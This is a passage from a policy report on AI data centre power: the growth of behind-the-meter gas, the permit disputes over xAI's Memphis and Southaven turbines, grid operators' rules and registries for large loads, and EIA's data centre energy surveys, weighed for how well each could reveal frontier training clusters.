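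Both studies looked at industries that were growing slowly, if at all, whereas AI developers are expanding fast. Google and Microsoft, two of the largest, have published their emissions for years. According to Guidi and colleagues, Google's emissions grew by 13 per cent in 2023, and Microsoft's were 29 per cent above their 2020 level. Disclosure did not prevent these increases, though it may have made them smaller.

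The cost of delay probably explains much of this. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that a grid connection can take as long as seven years and that an AI data centre can earn up to $10–12 billion per gigawatt, presumably each year. At $10 billion, a 300 MW cluster brings in about $740 million in 90 days. Over the same period, a carbon tax of $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide would cost the cluster about $38 million if it ran on simple turbines. An efficient gas plant would reduce that by $12 million. Few developers would wait even three months for such a saving, and the embarrassment of a poor place in a public ranking is a weaker incentive than a tax.

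Vantage's decision in Virginia fits this pattern, and so does the view of the energy research firm Enverus. Enverus attributes the move to on-site gas more to speed, availability and reliability than to climate aims, according to Business Report's *Grid delays push data center operators toward ‘behind-the-meter’ power*.

Clean supply is also limited. CETEx's *UK Data Centres* (2026) estimates that running all of Britain's data centres on renewables could require up to 610,000 hectares of land in a high-demand scenario, about two and a half times the area of Luxembourg. Data centres compete with wind and solar projects for grid connections and electricians. If a developer secures the output of an existing clean plant, its emissions figures improve while another customer's get worse.

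Disclosure is most likely to help when a developer can choose between two sites that would be ready at about the same time. Disclosure could also correct false impressions. Cleanview found that most developers' press releases mentioned renewables, but that almost none of the developers planned to build any in the short term. Gas fuelled about 75 per cent of the generating equipment Cleanview could identify.

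### The growth of on-site gas

Engineers call a power plant on the customer's side of the grid connection "behind the meter", because the utility's meter does not record its output. The grid operator may therefore not know a site's full demand. In February 2026 Cleanview counted 46 American data centres with plans for 56 GW of behind-the-meter power, about 30 per cent of all planned data centre capacity in the country. Developers announced 90 per cent of these projects in 2025.

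The announced total was about 90 GW by June, and Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* put it above 100 GW in October. In June, four sites had a combined 2 GW in operation, of which xAI owned or leased 1.5 GW. By October, capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled and operating capacity had nearly doubled, which implies a little under 4 GW in operation, more than the 3 GW Cleanview had expected by the end of the year.

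Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks fossil fuel projects, has a higher count of gas projects for American data centres, with 97 GW at the end of 2025 and 189 GW by August 2026, according to Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026). Both organisations warn that developers won't build everything they announce. The developer of Project Matador in Texas describes it as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work for months, because the company had not signed a tenant.

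Manufacturers can't supply large turbines fast enough, so developers buy whatever equipment is available. Cleanview found trailer-mounted generators, refurbished industrial turbines and turbines originally designed for aircraft and warships. Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, is to have 813 small generators, according to the Institute for Energy Research. Reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a car engine burns petrol, now account for nearly a quarter of the capacity that Global Energy Monitor found. Most of this equipment needs more gas per megawatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant does.

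AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) says that 97 GW of planned on-site generation would easily emit more than 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At 400 kg per megawatt-hour, the plants would reach that total by running at about 59 per cent of capacity, a cautious assumption for data centres. The estimate depends on developers building all 97 GW.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

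xAI was the first developer to use on-site gas on this scale. It announced its Colossus data centre in Memphis in June 2024 and soon installed gas turbines there. It relied on an exemption that it believed allowed it to run them for 364 days without a permit, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The company applied for permits about six months after it began operating as many as 35 turbines, as Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reported.

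On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines with equipment to remove most of their nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog (Tri-State Defender). xAI removed the other 20. The county's pollution board later dismissed an appeal against the permit by six votes to one. It accepted that the unpermitted turbines were gone and did not decide whether the company had ever needed permits for them. These details are from *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous digest of permits and court filings that is a useful guide to those records but less reliable than the originals.

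The digest also shows that the first site's primary source would have been hard to name. At the peak, the site had 35 turbines that could generate about 420 MW in total. The local utility had supplied 50 MW since August 2024, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company for the region, approved another 150 MW that November. Gas probably supplied most of the electricity at the peak, but after the company removed 20 turbines, the primary source would have depended on how much it used the rest.

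For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. An official given only the cluster's location would look to Tennessee, whose regulators have no authority over the plant's turbines. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality accepted that the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers, and told the company it needed no air permits.

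xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued both companies in April 2026. It argues that under federal rules a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even when it sits on a vehicle. It also alleges that the 27 turbines could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, when a new source that could emit 250 tons needs a permit and the best available pollution controls.

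Knowing that a data centre runs on gas is not enough to estimate its air pollution. The permit for the Memphis turbines lists potential emissions of about 87 tons of nitrogen oxides from roughly 250 MW, according to the digest. The NAACP's figure for Southaven covers at least 495 MW and implies about ten times as much pollution per megawatt. Both sites burn the same fuel and emit similar amounts of carbon dioxide, so pollution controls probably account for most of the difference.

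In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously to let xAI build the 41 permanent turbines. State emails in Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit* (2026) show that senior managers had set a January deadline for publishing the draft permit. The NAACP has appealed, arguing that the state should have required the company to pay for emission cuts elsewhere in the area.

The number of temporary turbines had grown to 59 by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). In August the company said it would replace them with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year. By October there were 69, and the state had let some run five months beyond the usual twelve because the permanent turbines were late (Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026)).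 The state maintains that the turbines comply with its rules.

The federal government sided with xAI. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that the lawsuit threatened national, economic and energy security, because the armed forces use the company's AI. Judge Debra Brown rejected that motion on 19 October and xAI's own on 30 October. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet decided whether to order the company to stop running them.

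By September 2025, xAI's consultants had sent Mississippi's regulator a list of the plant's turbines, which had a total output of 400.5 MW, according to the digest. The dispute was over whether the law required permits for them. Under a federal reporting duty, officials in Washington would have learned about the turbines earlier, but that would not have settled the permit question.

### Bring your own power, or bring clean power?

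The Trump administration encourages data centre developers to build their own power plants. Companies that sign its voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge promise not to pass the cost of their electricity supply on to households. A related PJM plan would have large new customers either bring new generation or reduce their use when the grid is short of power.

Supporters of this policy argue that it lets companies build quickly without making other customers pay for new power lines and plants. The Institute for Energy Research, a think tank that favours fossil fuels, adds that gas power can run day and night, unlike wind and solar. It also argues that data centres have not raised electricity prices. In 2025 electricity averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centres, against 14.39 cents elsewhere. This comparison can't show what prices would have been without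 the data centres. If the institute is right, though, there is less need to move data centres off the grid to protect households.

Analysts at the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council told AFP that small gas turbines pollute nearby neighbourhoods, worsen climate change and face less public oversight than utilities' power plants. They want cleaner power even where it takes longer to build.

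Some governments combine the two approaches. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand and cover at least 80 per cent of their annual electricity use with additional renewable power from within the country. An Irish developer can therefore install gas engines for reliability and pay for new wind farms to meet the renewable requirement.

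The disagreement is partly about how long developers will rely on gas. A gas plant can last for decades, and xAI is replacing its temporary turbines with a larger permanent plant. A developer may say it needs turbines only until the grid connection arrives, in which case a few years of higher emissions might seem acceptable in return for an earlier start.

A reporting duty could serve both a government that wants companies to supply their own power and one that requires clean supply. The first needs to know how many megawatts companies have installed, when each unit started and how much it can reliably deliver. The second needs hourly generation, the location of the contracted plants and the date each was built. Both need the megawatt-hours from each physical source. The choice of headline figure is less neutral, because a company with gas turbines and large wind contracts would look dirty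 in a published list of on-site plants but clean in a list of contracts.

### Fuel supply as a security question

A site with its own gas plant can keep running through a blackout, but only while gas arrives. One gigawatt of simple-cycle gas turbines burns about 250 million cubic feet a day, so a site cannot store enough to run for long. In February 2021, freezing weather in Texas cut gas production, power stations ran short of fuel, and the resulting blackouts stopped some of the equipment that produced and moved the gas. A cluster with on-site turbines might still have lost its gas supply.

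Two clusters in different counties may depend on the same gas pipeline. A government that knew only that both used gas would miss this. It would also need to know each cluster's type of gas delivery contract, since pipeline companies cut off customers with "interruptible" service first when capacity is short.

National gas supply may not keep up with demand. Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer* reports a Bloomberg forecast that American data centres will burn as much as 15 billion cubic feet of gas a day by 2035, more than twice the previous forecast. Total American demand would exceed production by about 11 billion cubic feet a day. Some experts expect producers to close the gap by opening new fields, which higher prices would encourage. A shortage on that scale is more likely to raise electricity and heating prices than to shut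 down training clusters, because their owners can outbid most other customers.

Equipment may be harder to replace than fuel. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. An accident or sabotage could therefore disable a site for a long time unless it had spare units or a grid connection.

Nuclear plants have different weaknesses. A reactor runs for 18 to 24 months on one load of fuel, which protects it from short interruptions in fuel supply. But it must shut down for several weeks to refuel, and a cluster beside it then needs power from the grid. Russia supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium for American reactors until Congress banned the imports in 2024, with waivers possible until 2028.

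For a training run abroad, the host country's fuel supply also matters. Singapore generates about 95 per cent of its electricity from gas and imports all of that gas, so a developer there depends on pipelines from neighbouring countries and on tankers. If the developer reported "grid" as its primary energy source, it would be correct, but its home government would learn nothing about that dependence. Officials assessing it would need to know which pipelines or terminals supply the site, what backup fuel the site holds and how many days that fuel would last, though the same details would be useful to a saboteur.

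## What electricity grid operators need to know

A company that wants grid power for a data centre has to apply for it, so the local utility often learns about a large site years before any AI regulator could. Grid operators need to know how much electricity the site will draw, where, from what date and how suddenly its demand may change. They care about the site's computers mainly because of their effect on that demand.

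### From application to full load

The developer first asks the local utility for service, giving the site, the maximum demand in megawatts, the date it wants power and a ramp schedule showing how demand will grow as the buildings fill with computers. In the region run by the grid operator PJM, the utility is normally already a transmission customer, so it notifies PJM of the new load and amends its own service agreement, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. PJM may therefore have no contract with the data centre itself.

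Engineers then model the grid with the new site running. They check whether a line or transformer would overload, and whether the voltage would stay within limits if a nearby line failed. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, can require up to three extra studies for a large load. For one of these, it charges a $10,000 application fee and takes a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if the site needs a detailed simulation of very fast electrical changes.

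If the grid is too weak, the utility has to build new lines, substations or transformers, which can take years. Some grid operators let a customer connect earlier if it accepts interruptions. SPP offers this service for up to seven years, by which time the customer should have arranged a firm supply.

The utility should test the site before it begins normal operation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, described suitable tests in its industry alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Where possible, the site runs at full load and at no load, and engineers raise and lower the voltage by 10 per cent with the computers installed.

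Demand grows in stages. A 300 MW campus might draw 60 MW when its first building opens and take another year or two to reach its maximum.

### Duplicate requests, late projects and hidden generators

Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data centre and applies to three utilities to find out which can connect it first. If all three include the project in their forecasts, the combined forecasts will count 1,500 MW of demand instead of 500 MW. The utilities may not notice the duplication, because a developer can apply through subsidiaries with different names. Knowing each applicant's ultimate parent company would make duplicates easier to find, but a regional grid operator would still miss a second application in another region.

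PJM tries to exclude weak projects from its forecast by asking for evidence of commitment. Under PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation*, a project due within three years can enter the forecast if it has a construction commitment or an obligation to take electric service, while one due in three to eight years can enter without a construction commitment. PJM (2025) told FERC that it also needs demand figures and ramp rates from the utilities that submit forecasts.

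SPP also requires deposits, which FERC expected to discourage speculative requests. They probably deter landholders hoping to attract a tenant. But a data centre with 300 MW of IT power costs about $11 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, so its developer could easily pay a few hundred thousand dollars to apply in several places.

The forecast growth in demand is large and changes quickly. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. ComEd, the utility for Chicago, submitted a forecast of an 11 GW increase by 2040, 6 GW more than in its forecast a year earlier. In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast for the 2030 peak by 875 MW after improving its methods.

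A wrong start date can be expensive even when the project is real. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available, and its July 2026 auction for this capacity reached the price cap of $325 per megawatt-day, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. If PJM bought capacity at that price for a 500 MW site that opened a year late, the cost would be

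500 × 325 × 365 ≈ $59 million.

Other customers would pay most of the cost unless a contract assigned it to the developer. But if a site opens earlier than expected, PJM may not have enough power stations to supply it.

On-site generation can hide some or all of a data centre's demand from the utility. If a data centre uses 400 MW and produces 300 MW with its own gas turbines, the utility's meter shows only 100 MW. If the turbines fail, the site's demand on the grid may suddenly rise by 300 MW. A planner who knew only the meter reading would not have reserved capacity for that increase.

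In December 2025 FERC found that PJM's rules for behind-the-meter generation were no longer just and reasonable. PJM has since proposed letting a retail customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its demand, with some exemptions, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). For a 400 MW data centre with 300 MW of on-site generation, PJM would then have to plan for 350 MW instead of 100 MW.

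### Demand that changes within a second

Operators have to keep electricity supply and demand equal at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles per second. When demand drops suddenly, frequency and voltage rise. Operators handle ordinary changes easily because millions of customers switch appliances on and off at different times.

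The chips in a training cluster work in step, and many of them pause together to exchange results or save a copy of the model. Meta, which trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 chips, reported in its 2024 paper on the model that such pauses could change a data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a US grid operator, limits large loads to a change of 20 MW per minute unless it directs otherwise. Under that limit, a change of 30 MW would have to take at least a minute and a half.

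Repeated swings in a cluster's power demand can be worse than a single one. Generators and power lines have natural frequencies at which they oscillate. If the cluster's demand rises and falls at one of those frequencies, the oscillation can grow, much as a bridge may sway more and more under people walking in step, and it can spread far from the site.

Developers can reduce the swings in power demand by giving idle chips pointless calculations, which wastes electricity, or by installing batteries to absorb the changes. Some of Nvidia's newer server racks store a little energy in their power supplies for this purpose. A planner therefore needs to know both the maximum load and what equipment smooths it.

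The other danger is that a site suddenly disconnects from the grid. Data centres have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that takes over when the grid's voltage is abnormal and runs the computers until backup generators start. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that these systems, cooling drives and other protective equipment can cut or restore a site's demand faster than operators' planning models account for.

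On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and NERC's review recorded six voltage disturbances in 82 seconds. Operators of many data centres had set their uninterruptible power supplies to stay on backup power after three disturbances within a minute. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand, as much as one and a half large nuclear reactors produce.

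There was no blackout and frequency rose only slightly, but grid operators had to bring the voltage down, and data centre staff had to reconnect their sites by hand over several hours. Each UPS had worked as its owner intended. The danger came from many of them responding to the same fault in the same way, which no single owner could have foreseen from its own records.

Nobody has shown that these 60 sites contained frontier training clusters, so the incident is evidence about power protection more than about AI training. But a single one-gigawatt campus could now cause a loss two-thirds as large. In response to another incident on 22 July 2026, PJM has also proposed rules on how large computing sites should ride through short disturbances, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

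### NERC's alert and proposed standards

NERC issued its alert on 4 May 2026 at Level 3, the highest of its three levels. It had issued only two Level 3 alerts before in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden load reductions and oscillations that left "little or no room for real-time responses". A previous alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for customers with large loads.

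The first of the seven actions in the alert is to collect better data. For each computing site, planners should obtain:

- its minimum and maximum demand in each season, with a schedule for any expansion;
- how fast its demand can rise or fall, in megawatts per minute;
- the share of its electricity that goes to computers, as opposed to cooling and other equipment;
- the settings of its UPS and other protective devices, including when it would leave the grid and return;
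- its on-site generation and when it would use it;
- what the site is for, such as data storage, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining.

The last item could include a percentage for each use. Another action calls for a new review if an owner converts a site to a significantly different use, and NERC gives the example of a cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training facility. This is the closest any of the grid rules comes to Belfield's interest in training runs, though planners ask because they want to know how the load will behave.

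NERC addressed the alert to grid companies, and data centres had no duty under it. Grid companies face no penalty for ignoring the recommended actions, but they had to answer 33 questions about those actions by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). A utility can require the same data before it connects a new site, but it has less power over a site that is already running.

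Mandatory reliability standards for computing loads are coming. FERC directed NERC to file them in July (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). By mid-October the proposed standards had passed NERC's final ballot. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

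NERC can enforce standards only against companies on its register, so it has also proposed a new category, "Computational Load Entity". The draft criteria have a lower threshold of 20 MW at 60 kilovolts, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) adds that a site must have at least 1 MW of computing load. If NERC keeps both the 20 MW threshold and the higher one for its new standards, a 30 MW data centre could be on the register without having to meet those standards.

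### FERC's orders and PJM's registry

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules for large loads were adequate or propose better ones. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kilovolts. The orders cover application and study procedures, the cost of upgrades, customers that can reduce their demand, and power plants built near large loads. They do not bind utilities outside the six regions, but White & Case notes that FERC left a wider rulemaking open.

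In August, PJM asked FERC to approve its own plan, which included a Large Load Registry and a new way of handling shortages. New sites of at least 50 MW that had not brought or secured their own power supply by June 2027 would have had to reduce their demand before other customers did. PJM intended to share the registry with states and utilities, and they would choose which sites had to cut demand.

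FERC allowed the registry from 12 October 2026 but rejected the plan to curtail new large loads first, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM may submit a revised plan, but Kearney of Reuters writes that it would have to explain why data centres should lose power before other large users. FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power first, but wanted state regulators to make that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

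Utilities must report their large customers to the registry, according to Fox 32 Chicago. The registry covers existing and new loads that reach 50 MW at one site, which may have several connections within a one-mile radius (Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*). The next table compares the registry with the data that NERC recommends collecting. Some details of the registry come from a version that PJM (2026) presented in June, before filing the plan.

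| Item | PJM's registry | NERC's recommended data |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes. The June version listed the grid zone and delivery point | Not listed, but planners know where a site connects |
| Ownership | No owner field in the June version, which named the utility and electricity supplier | Not listed |
| Primary energy source | Backup generation and its fuel, and whether the site brings its own supply | On-site generation |
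| Electrical power | Megawatts and ramp schedule | Seasonal range, growth and speed of change |
| Computing power | Not among the reported fields | Not listed |
| Use of the site | A general description in the June version | AI training, inference, storage or mining |

The registry records location and electrical power well, but it records energy source only in part. A data centre with diesel backup generators might burn diesel for a few hours a year and use grid electricity the rest of the time. An official who saw "diesel" in the registry and took it as the centre's primary energy source would greatly overestimate how much diesel it burns.

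The lack of an owner field is understandable because PJM deals with utilities, but it may cause problems. If two subsidiaries of one developer each had a 40 MW data centre on neighbouring plots, a utility that treated them as separate customers would report neither.

PJM wants to make the registry more useful, so in November it asked FERC for permission to treat each large load's registered demand as a baseline and study any increase. A 300 MW campus that wanted to use 400 MW would need a study for the extra 100 MW, even though the site already had a connection.

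### Senate Bill 6 in Texas

Texas passed its own law on large loads, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. Most of the state is on a separate grid with few links to neighbouring grids, so FERC has little authority over it. The law applies mainly to customers with a demand of 75 MW or more, although state regulators can set a lower threshold.

To address duplicate requests, the law requires a customer to disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that it controls the site. Developers can still apply in several places, but these requirements let planners count such projects once or give them less weight.

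Customers must also report backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand. In an emergency, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can direct them to use those generators or reduce their demand. New large loads that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut them off when it has to impose blackouts. PJM could not get FERC's approval for a similar priority, but the Texas legislature did not need that approval because it was setting rules for its own state.

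### Who pays for the grid

Utilities usually recover the cost of new lines from many customers over several decades. This is reasonable when everyone benefits, but it can leave households paying for equipment that a single data centre needed. Regulators have to know which customer caused the cost to assign it differently.

The cost of transmission per megawatt of new demand varies widely. In New Jersey, the Union of Concerned Scientists lists eight transmission projects approved in 2024 that it attributes to data centres. They cost $14.5 million in total for about 146 MW of demand, or about $100,000 per megawatt. Buckeye, a power cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth around northern Virginia had led to $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM, or $1.2 million per megawatt. Buckeye has an interest in the outcome because its members help to pay for PJM's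 grid. But its higher figure is plausible because it covers long regional lines, while the New Jersey projects were small and local.

SPP has proposed a limit on the upgrade costs that other customers share. For each new or modified connection point, they would pay up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower, and the new customer would pay the rest. The limit would be $25 million for any load above 50 MW. If a 300 MW data centre needed $100 million of upgrades, it would pay $75 million, over up to 40 years.

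Cancelled projects need a different remedy, because the utility may already have built the line. New England's grid operator and transmission owners have proposed contracts with an exit fee and financial security. Operators need to know who owns a project as well as how much power it will draw, because a special-purpose company's promise to pay is worth little without a guarantee from a wealthier parent.

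The Department of Energy similarly argued in a filing to FERC that PJM could assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible if it tracked whether projects entered service or were "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

Incomplete data on large loads has already helped delay one of PJM's plans. After two auctions failed to attract enough capacity, PJM proposed a special purchase of up to 6,831 MW, with the cost divided among utility areas according to their expected growth. FERC accepted the purchase on 29 September 2026 but suspended it for five months, as National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* explains. One of FERC's concerns was that PJM's measure of growth might miss large loads already included in the baseline forecast. An area whose new data centres were in the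 baseline could pay too little, and customers elsewhere would make up the difference.

FERC approves the wholesale charges, but states decide how to divide them among retail customers. The cost of the same transmission line could therefore raise household bills in one state and fall mainly on data centres in another. Better records of large loads would help state regulators set separate rates, but regulators would still have to judge what division is fair.

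Texas also has to decide how to divide transmission costs among customers. It has traditionally based each customer's share on its demand during the 15 minutes of highest grid demand in each month from June to September. A data centre that predicts those four periods and cuts its demand during them can avoid much of the charge while using the grid heavily for the rest of the year. Senate Bill 6 ordered regulators to review the method. To judge alternatives, regulators need to know a site's demand over time as well as its maximum.

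### Which loads are training frontier models?

A threshold of 50 MW covers today's largest training clusters if they use the grid. A cluster at the 2023 executive order's computing threshold needs 150 to 180 MW with H100s and about 116 MW with B200s. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, it would need roughly 44 MW of IT power, or 48 to 61 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.4. Some clusters with that computing capacity could therefore fall below the grid rules' 50 MW threshold.

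A data centre with no grid connection can fall outside grid reporting requirements, whatever its size. For example, Vantage's gas-powered site in Virginia currently has no delivery point for a utility to report to the grid operator, PJM.

Most sites on the registry will not be used for frontier training. A steelworks, a cloud data centre and a training cluster may each draw 300 MW. The "AI training" label that NERC recommends would distinguish the cluster from the steelworks, but it would also apply to a site where a company trains hundreds of small models. The label omits the developer's name, the training compute and the dates of a run. A site that reported half its work as training last year may now do much more training.

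A grid operator may also have no reason to notice when an owner installs more efficient chips, because the site's computing power can then double or triple without any increase in its electricity demand.

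## Reporting rules for energy statistics, the environment and AI safety

PJM's registry shows how much power a large site may draw, but not how many megawatt-hours it uses, and it covers only one region. No American authority has a measured national total. The usual figure for 2023, 176 terawatt-hours or about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, comes from a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The laboratory's researchers estimate consumption from shipments of servers and other equipment, the typical consumption of each device and simulations of cooling. With this method, Smith and colleagues project that data centres will use 11.8 per cent of American electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent.

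Measured data would give such models more reliable inputs. Environmental regulators want similar data to find out what each site burns, emits and takes from the water supply, while AI safety laws cover AI models and the companies that develop them. Governments can collect part of the information Belfield wants under several of these rules, although none was written to find training clusters.

### The abandoned survey of cryptocurrency miners

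Congress created the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, in 1977, after oil shortages during which the government had relied on figures that companies supplied voluntarily and many politicians distrusted. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), draws on this history to argue for data centre transparency.

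EIA's first attempt to survey large computing sites targeted cryptocurrency miners, companies that earn digital coins by running huge numbers of calculations. The agency had preliminarily estimated that they used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of American electricity. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, which was a good reason to survey the miners.

A federal agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions normally needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), after two periods of public comment. In February 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) began a survey under an emergency authorisation, which let it skip the comment periods. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued. Utility Dive reported that the council objected to the lack of a full review and argued that some of the questions were about proprietary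 data. EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any data it had collected.

The case ended without a final ruling on whether EIA could have asked the same questions after a normal review. Later that year, EIA announced that it would start again with a notice and public comments.

### The 2026 pilots

Tristan Abbey, who became head of the EIA in September 2025, took a slower approach with data centres. He told Reuters that the agency would assemble "a patchwork quilt" of facts before starting a main survey, according to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

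On 25 March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilots, using online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in these areas. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling and "server metrics", which might include the computing hardware. EIA asked each company about at least one data centre in the area. It could therefore use the answers to check whether companies understood the questions and had the data, but not to calculate a total for any region.

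Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to EIA in the same week to support a mandatory annual survey. EIA replied in a letter of 9 April 2026 that the pilots had to be voluntary because they ran under a generic clearance, which OMB gives in advance for a series of small tests. The senators still claimed success. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Warren's Senate office, announced that EIA had for the first time set out plans for a mandatory survey. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands*, citing WIRED, adds that the survey would be nationwide and follow the pilots.

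### Form EIA-872

EIA proposed the national survey in the Federal Register on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes a new annual form, EIA-872, for every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a combined 12,200 hours a year on the form, at a cost of $1,158,268.

That is just under nine hours and about $830 for each respondent. If 15 companies had reported, the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule on AI models and clusters would have taken each of them about 330 hours a year, nearly 40 times as long. This suggests that basic facts about a site take little time to report, and that most of the time spent on the Commerce rule would have gone to its questions about models.

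A threshold of 1 MW is low. That is enough power for about 770 H100s in their servers, whereas a cluster at the 2023 executive order's threshold needs about 130 MW for its computers alone. EIA estimates 1,400 respondents, fewer than the 2,132 American data centres that Guidi and colleagues mapped. This may be because many of those data centres are smaller than 1 MW, or because EIA expects one respondent to answer for several buildings.

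A data centre on the EIA form can be a building or a clearly separate part of one, together with its cooling and backup power. A campus also counts if its buildings share electricity and cooling, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Whether Abilene is one data centre under this definition would be debatable, because Oracle's eight buildings and Microsoft's two may share some equipment but not all of it. If EIA received one form for all ten buildings, it could not separate the two competing developers' electricity use.

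The form will probably cover energy use, and perhaps energy sources, much better than computing power. According to EIA's notice, the form's subject is energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice. EIA also did not state there whether companies would have to answer, despite the senators' announcement in April.

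EIA can compel answers under a 1974 law that it uses for many of its other surveys. Whether it does so here matters because a few sites now account for so much of the demand. If Colossus 2 ran at 946 MW for a year, it would use the equivalent of nearly 5 per cent of the estimated electricity use of all US data centres in 2023. A voluntary survey could get answers from 1,390 data centres and still be badly wrong if the ten that did not respond were the largest.

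Comments close on 26 January 2027. EIA must then publish a second notice and send the form to OMB, so the survey is unlikely to be approved before the spring. EIA intends to carry it out in 2027 and ask about the previous calendar year. A training run between January and March 2027 would therefore first affect the figures EIA collects in 2028, probably long after the developer released the model.

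### What EIA may do with the answers

EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The act lets a statistical agency promise companies that it will use their answers only for statistics. An employee who knowingly discloses an individual answer can go to prison for up to five years.

Because of this promise, EIA cannot give a company's form to a regulator that wants to enforce a rule against the company. If a site reported three times as much electricity to EIA as its owner had declared to an environmental agency, EIA's statisticians could ask the owner about the figure but could not report the owner to the agency. Nor could EIA give the form to AI safety officials who suspected an undeclared training run.

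Companies are more likely to answer EIA honestly if their answers cannot lead to a fine, and a national total is only as accurate as the answers used to calculate it. EIA also has to avoid revealing a site by accident. If one campus used 90 per cent of the data centre electricity in a small state, competitors could work out roughly how much it used from a published state total, so EIA would probably withhold that total or combine it with a neighbouring state's.

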